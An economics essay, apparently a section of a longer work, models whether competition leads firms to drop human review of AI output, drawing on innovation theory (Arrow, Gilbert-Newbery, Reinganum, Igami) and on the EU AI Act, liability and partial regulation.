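Larger cost gaps can drive out many established producers. *Innovation, Licensing and Coopetition Under Imperfect Appropriation Regime and Market Uncertainty* describes how this happened with steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Their costs were about 20% lower than those of the large integrated mills that make steel from iron ore. If only one company had run minimills, a 20% saving would have been drastic only if the elasticity of demand for steel were at least 5, which is very unlikely for such a basic material. But many companies could build them. By the k-drastic formula, five companies would have been enough at an elasticity of 1, and ten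 at an elasticity of 0.5.

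## Would overseen firms simply copy the practice?

An overseen firm can match an unsupervised entrant by dismissing its own reviewers, and the entrant has no legal means of stopping it. Integrated steel companies, by contrast, could match the minimills that undercut them only by building new plants.

Arrow deliberately left this possibility out of his comparison. He ignored the problem of appropriability, the difficulty of keeping the gains from an invention to oneself, although he describes it at length in the same chapter. Someone who buys unprotected information can reproduce it at little or no cost. A firm that uses a new method reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Dropping review is even harder to protect, because a firm can't patent a decision to stop employing reviewers, and the dismissed reviewers will know about it when they apply for jobs elsewhere.

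Rivals will find it harder to copy the first firm's knowledge of which checks it can safely drop. But they can gain that knowledge by auditing their own work, or wait to see whether the first firm gets into trouble.

### If every firm drops review

Suppose every overseen firm in the running example lowers its unit cost from 100 to 90 by dropping review. The firms undercut each other until the price is 90. Customers buy 60 units instead of 50, no firm earns more than before, and no firm has to leave the market. A single entrant with the same saving would have earned about 500.

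Copying has the same effect when the saving is drastic. If dropping review lowers unit cost to 40, a firm that had the practice to itself would charge 95. Once every firm has adopted it, the price is 40. The price then falls to c' whether the saving is above or below Arrow's threshold.

Human oversight can therefore disappear from a market even if no overseen firm closes. It may also be harder to bring back than if one entrant had taken over the market. Overseen firms can return if a lone entrant charges more than 100, but when many firms have dropped review, competition holds the price at 90, and a firm that rehired its reviewers would lose 10 on every unit.

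This outcome requires copying to be nearly free. Gilbert describes a case in which the price falls to the new unit cost as soon as two firms have the better method. The second firm would earn nothing from the method, so it won't pay anything to acquire it, and the first firm keeps its advantage without a patent. If a firm must pay for severance and new testing software to drop review, fierce price competition could discourage copying in the same way.

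Copying is more attractive when firms compete on quantity. An overseen firm with a unit cost of 100 earns 178 against one entrant with a unit cost of 90. If it drops review too, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400. Its profit rises by 222, so copying is worthwhile in the first year if the change costs less than that.

If the firms agreed to keep their reviewers, each would have a reason to break the agreement. A firm gains 267 by dropping review if its rival keeps it, and 222 if its rival has dropped it too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a similar result about replacing workers with AI. In its model, automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would not be self-enforcing.

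Their firms can end up poorer, because laid-off workers spend less and each firm bears only a fraction of the lost demand it causes. But in the running example, each firm earns 400 without review instead of 278, so neither has a reason to want an agreement. They might want one if a scandal at one firm put customers off the whole industry.

### Who moves first?

The first firm to stop human review gains an advantage only until its rivals do the same. If that advantage is worth 500 a year and rivals need three months to copy the change, the firm earns 125. It won't make the change if preparing for it costs 200. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, makes the general point that rapid imitation leaves an innovator with low margins and therefore little incentive to innovate. Fear of being copied could therefore discourage firms from removing human oversight when doing so requires a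 large investment in testing. But if a firm only has to lay off its reviewers, even a few weeks' lead may make the change profitable.

A firm's existing profit also affects how much it gains from dropping review. Suppose a monopolist that is safe from new competitors has a unit cost of 100, charges 125 and earns 625. If dropping review saves it 10 per unit, it lowers its price to 120 and earns 900, a gain of 275. If a firm in a competitive market made the same saving and its rivals could not copy it, its profit would rise from zero to 500. Economists call this difference the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had.

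| Saving per unit | Gain for a firm in a competitive market | Gain for a protected monopolist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 500 | 275 | 225 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,875 | 625 |
| 60 | 3,025 | 2,400 | 625 |

Arrow proves that the difference between an innovation's value to a competitive firm and its value to a monopolist grows with the saving until the innovation becomes drastic, and then stays equal to the monopolist's old profit. In relative terms, the difference is largest for small savings. A saving of 1 is worth twice as much to the competitive firm, and a saving of 60 only about a quarter more. Oversight is often a small share of cost, so the monopolist's weaker incentive to drop it could matter. If dropping review cost 400 up front and saved 10 per unit for one year, only the competitive firm would do it.

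In a competitive market, the replacement effect gives no reason to expect newcomers to adopt a new method before established firms do. Established firms there earn no monopoly profit that the method would replace, so they gain as much from it as newcomers. The effect is more relevant to a company with no competitors in its city or for its product.

### Paying to keep a newcomer out

Few monopolists are as safe from competition as the one in Arrow's model. Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist threatened by a newcomer may value an innovation more than the newcomer does. In a later survey, Gilbert described their model as an auction in which the firm that spends the most on research wins a patent.

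Suppose the patent covers a method that saves 10 per unit, and that the two firms would compete on quantity if the newcomer won. The newcomer would then earn 544, so it would bid up to that amount. The monopolist would earn 900 if it won and 178 if it lost, so it would bid up to 722. It can pay more because two competing firms earn less in total than one monopolist. If the saving were drastic, the newcomer would earn the full monopoly profit, and both firms would bid up to the same amount.

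A monopolist can't buy the exclusive right to work without reviewers, but it might still keep a newcomer out by dropping review first. A newcomer without reviewers earns 544 a year against a monopolist with a unit cost of 100, but only 400 against one that has also cut its cost to 90. If entering the market costs the equivalent of 450 a year, the newcomer enters only if the monopolist keeps its reviewers. The monopolist therefore earns 900 a year if it drops review, compared with 178 if it keeps review and the newcomer enters.

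If entry costs only 300 a year, the newcomer enters whether or not the established firm drops review. Dropping review then raises the established firm's profit by 222, less than the 275 it would gain if nobody could enter. The threat of entry therefore speeds up the loss of oversight mainly where the established firm's lower cost would deter the newcomer.

A monopolist that could dismiss its reviewers overnight might not need to dismiss them in advance. A newcomer that expected this response would plan on earning 400, and would stay out if entry cost more than that. The monopolist could then keep its reviewers if it preferred them to the extra 275 a year.

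Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the argument depends on nobody being able to sell a patent after winning it. If patents can be sold, the firm that is better at research wins the race. The equivalent here would be an overseen monopolist buying an unsupervised entrant. The two firms together earn 722 as competitors and could earn 900 as one company without reviewers, so both could gain from a deal. The merger would end oversight at the established firm as well, unless competition authorities blocked it.

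Gilbert also points out that the result changes when the established firm already has competitors. With many similar firms in the market, a newcomer may value a small cost reduction more than any of them does.

Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, challenged the assumption that the highest spender always wins. In her model, spending more makes early success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the established firm invests less than its challenger. Until one of them succeeds, the monopolist in the running example earns 625 a year and the challenger earns nothing. The monopolist therefore has less reason to hurry. If the saving is 60, succeeding a year earlier is worth 3,025 to the challenger but only 2,400 to the monopolist, provided the challenger would not have succeeded that year. Gilbert notes that the monopolist invests less for drastic innovations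 and some smaller ones, but that for other small innovations it is easy to construct examples in which it invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

Both arguments fit firms that develop their own technology better than firms that buy it. A company can work on tests that show when its AI needs no reviewer, and it may succeed sooner by spending more. But if every firm rents the same model from the same developer, much of the progress that makes reviewers unnecessary reaches them all at once.

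### The disruption of switching

All of these models assume that a firm's cost falls as soon as it adopts the new method. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, argue that costs often rise first. They cite research on Japanese steel plants that switched to a new type of furnace in the 1950s and 1960s. Productivity fell by about 14% at first and took three years to return to near its old level. At General Motors in the 1980s, robots that had worked well in pilot projects damaged cars and each other once whole factories depended on them.

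A disruption costs more to a firm with a high profit margin, because the firm loses more on each sale it misses. Suppose two firms each sell 50 units a year at a unit cost of 100. One has close rivals and charges 101, while the other has market power and charges 125. Dropping human review would save each firm 10 per unit, but neither could sell anything for the first four months. The first firm would lose about 17 in profit and the second about 417. Each would then save about 333 over the remaining eight months, so only the first would come out ahead within the year.

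The second firm would still gain in later years, so a patient owner would make the change anyway. Holmes and colleagues find that a rival can outbid an established firm for a new method if the disruption lasts long enough. In their simplest model, where the established firm has only a small cost advantage, the disruption must last more than twice as long as the period of lower costs that follows, adjusted for later profits being worth less. Dropping review would rarely disrupt a firm for that long.

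The disruption could still be serious. A bookkeeping firm might find that nothing goes wrong when it stops checking one type of invoice, then discover that errors build on each other when it stops checking all of them. By then, its experienced reviewers may have taken other jobs. A newcomer that never employed reviewers doesn't have to make this change, and it makes its mistakes while it has few customers. That gives it an advantage over an established firm with a reputation to lose.

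### What hard-disk makers did

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Mitsuru Igami (2011) studied these competing motives using data on makers of computer hard disks from 1981 to 1998. Desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks during this period. Many established firms were slow to change, and firms that made only the older size had disappeared by the turn of the century.

Igami first estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and how much profit each firm could make with the old product, the new one or both. He then inferred the cost of launching the new disk from when firms chose to launch it. Finally, he simulated the industry with firms ignoring one motive at a time, such as the wish to launch before a rival or the fear of losing sales of their old disks.

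Established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt newcomers and could launch the new disk for substantially less, but they were still slower to do it. Igami attributes at least 51% of the delay to cannibalization, the loss of sales of the firms' own old disks to their new ones. This is the replacement effect in an industry with several competing firms, and it outweighed the motives in Gilbert and Newbery's argument.

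The study is about a new product, so its findings may not apply to a cheaper way of making the same one. The closest parallel is a firm considering selling unreviewed work at a lower price alongside its reviewed service. Many of the buyers would be the firm's existing customers. An unsupervised entrant has no such customers to lose and could well offer the cheaper version first.

Offshoring, in which a firm moves production to a cheaper country, resembles dropping review more closely, because it lowers the cost of an existing product and no firm can own the idea. In a preliminary paper, *Offshoring as Process Innovation*, Igami (2013) finds that hard-disk makers had more to gain from moving production as more of their rivals moved. Firms became more and more likely to either move or leave the industry. Igami concludes that the option of moving had the effect of a "drastic" innovation in the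 long run.

The running example partly matches Igami's estimates. It differs in that the gain from dropping review is smaller once the rival has done it, 222 instead of 267. But if the overseen firm has fixed costs of 200 a year, it makes a loss if it keeps its reviewers and a profit of 200 if it lets them go. It therefore has to copy its rival or close, and human oversight ends in both cases.

### When a firm is not free to copy

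Overseen firms can copy an entrant only if they are allowed to. The EU's AI Act is the broadest legal obstacle. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

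These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. But the EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on individuals, so a lender can't simply drop human oversight in the meantime.

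The delay also makes dropping review less attractive for a firm that would have to reverse the decision. A firm that saved 500 a year from October 2026 would save about 580 by December 2027. If finding and training new reviewers would cost it 600, it is better off keeping the ones it has.

Article 14 generally leaves open how much checking a firm must do. Most high-risk systems do not need a person to approve each output, although the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification. A firm could therefore employ far fewer reviewers than it does today and still comply. If it cut spending on review from $3 to 30 cents per unit, it would achieve nine-tenths of the entrant's saving.

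California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is much narrower. It protects employees and doesn't affect whether anyone checks the product. Suppose a company with annual costs of $100 million dismisses 50 people a year, and a manager who costs $60 an hour spends two hours on each case. Leaving the decisions to AI would save the company $6,000 a year, which is far too little to affect its prices.

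Professional licences can require a human signature on the product itself. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every document filed for a client, and by signing certifies having made reasonable inquiries. No law firm can drop this step, however reliable its AI becomes. But people who represent themselves can use AI to draft their own documents. If buyers see drafting software as a good enough substitute for a lawyer, the software company has a cost advantage that law firms can't copy.

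Labour contracts create a similar gap when they specify who checks the work. An established firm may have to wait until the contract expires to change this, or risk a strike. Holmes and colleagues note that some firms shut down for long periods before they could change their work rules, and others never managed to. A newcomer without a union contract avoids the problem.

Even when firms are free to copy the practice, liability affects whether they want to. In the earlier $10 example, dropping $3 of review saves a firm $1.80 per unit if each missed error costs it $100, but loses it 60 cents if each costs $300. Suppose courts award $300 per error, but a small entrant could pay only a third of its claims before going bankrupt. Its owners would expect to lose about $100 per error, so they would still gain by dropping review. A large firm with enough assets to pay in full would not. Compulsory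 insurance could remove this difference if insurers charged unsupervised firms for the extra errors.

### Rules that bind only some sellers

The effects of a duty to keep human oversight depend heavily on who has to obey it. Suppose ten firms compete on quantity, each with a unit cost of 100 that it could cut by 10 by dropping review. If the law requires all ten to keep their reviewers, their costs stay equal and none can undercut the others by dropping review. If there is no law, all ten can drop review and stay in business.

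Now suppose the law binds only five of the ten firms. The other five drop review, and their unit cost falls to 90. As in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, five such firms are enough to drive out all the overseen ones. The law was meant to preserve oversight, but it stops the overseen firms from copying their rivals and so drives the only firms that practise oversight out of the market.

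The AI Act largely avoids this problem within the EU's market because it also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce results for use there. It gives European firms less protection abroad. A recruitment agency in Spain that uses AI to screen applicants for a Brazilian employer will have to comply with the Act, while its competitors in Brazil will not.

Exemptions for small employers could be just as damaging. Labour laws often exempt firms below a certain number of employees, and an AI-run firm may have only a handful, even with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. If a duty to review AI work had such an exemption, it would bind the overseen firms but not their most dangerous rivals. A threshold based on sales would cover both.
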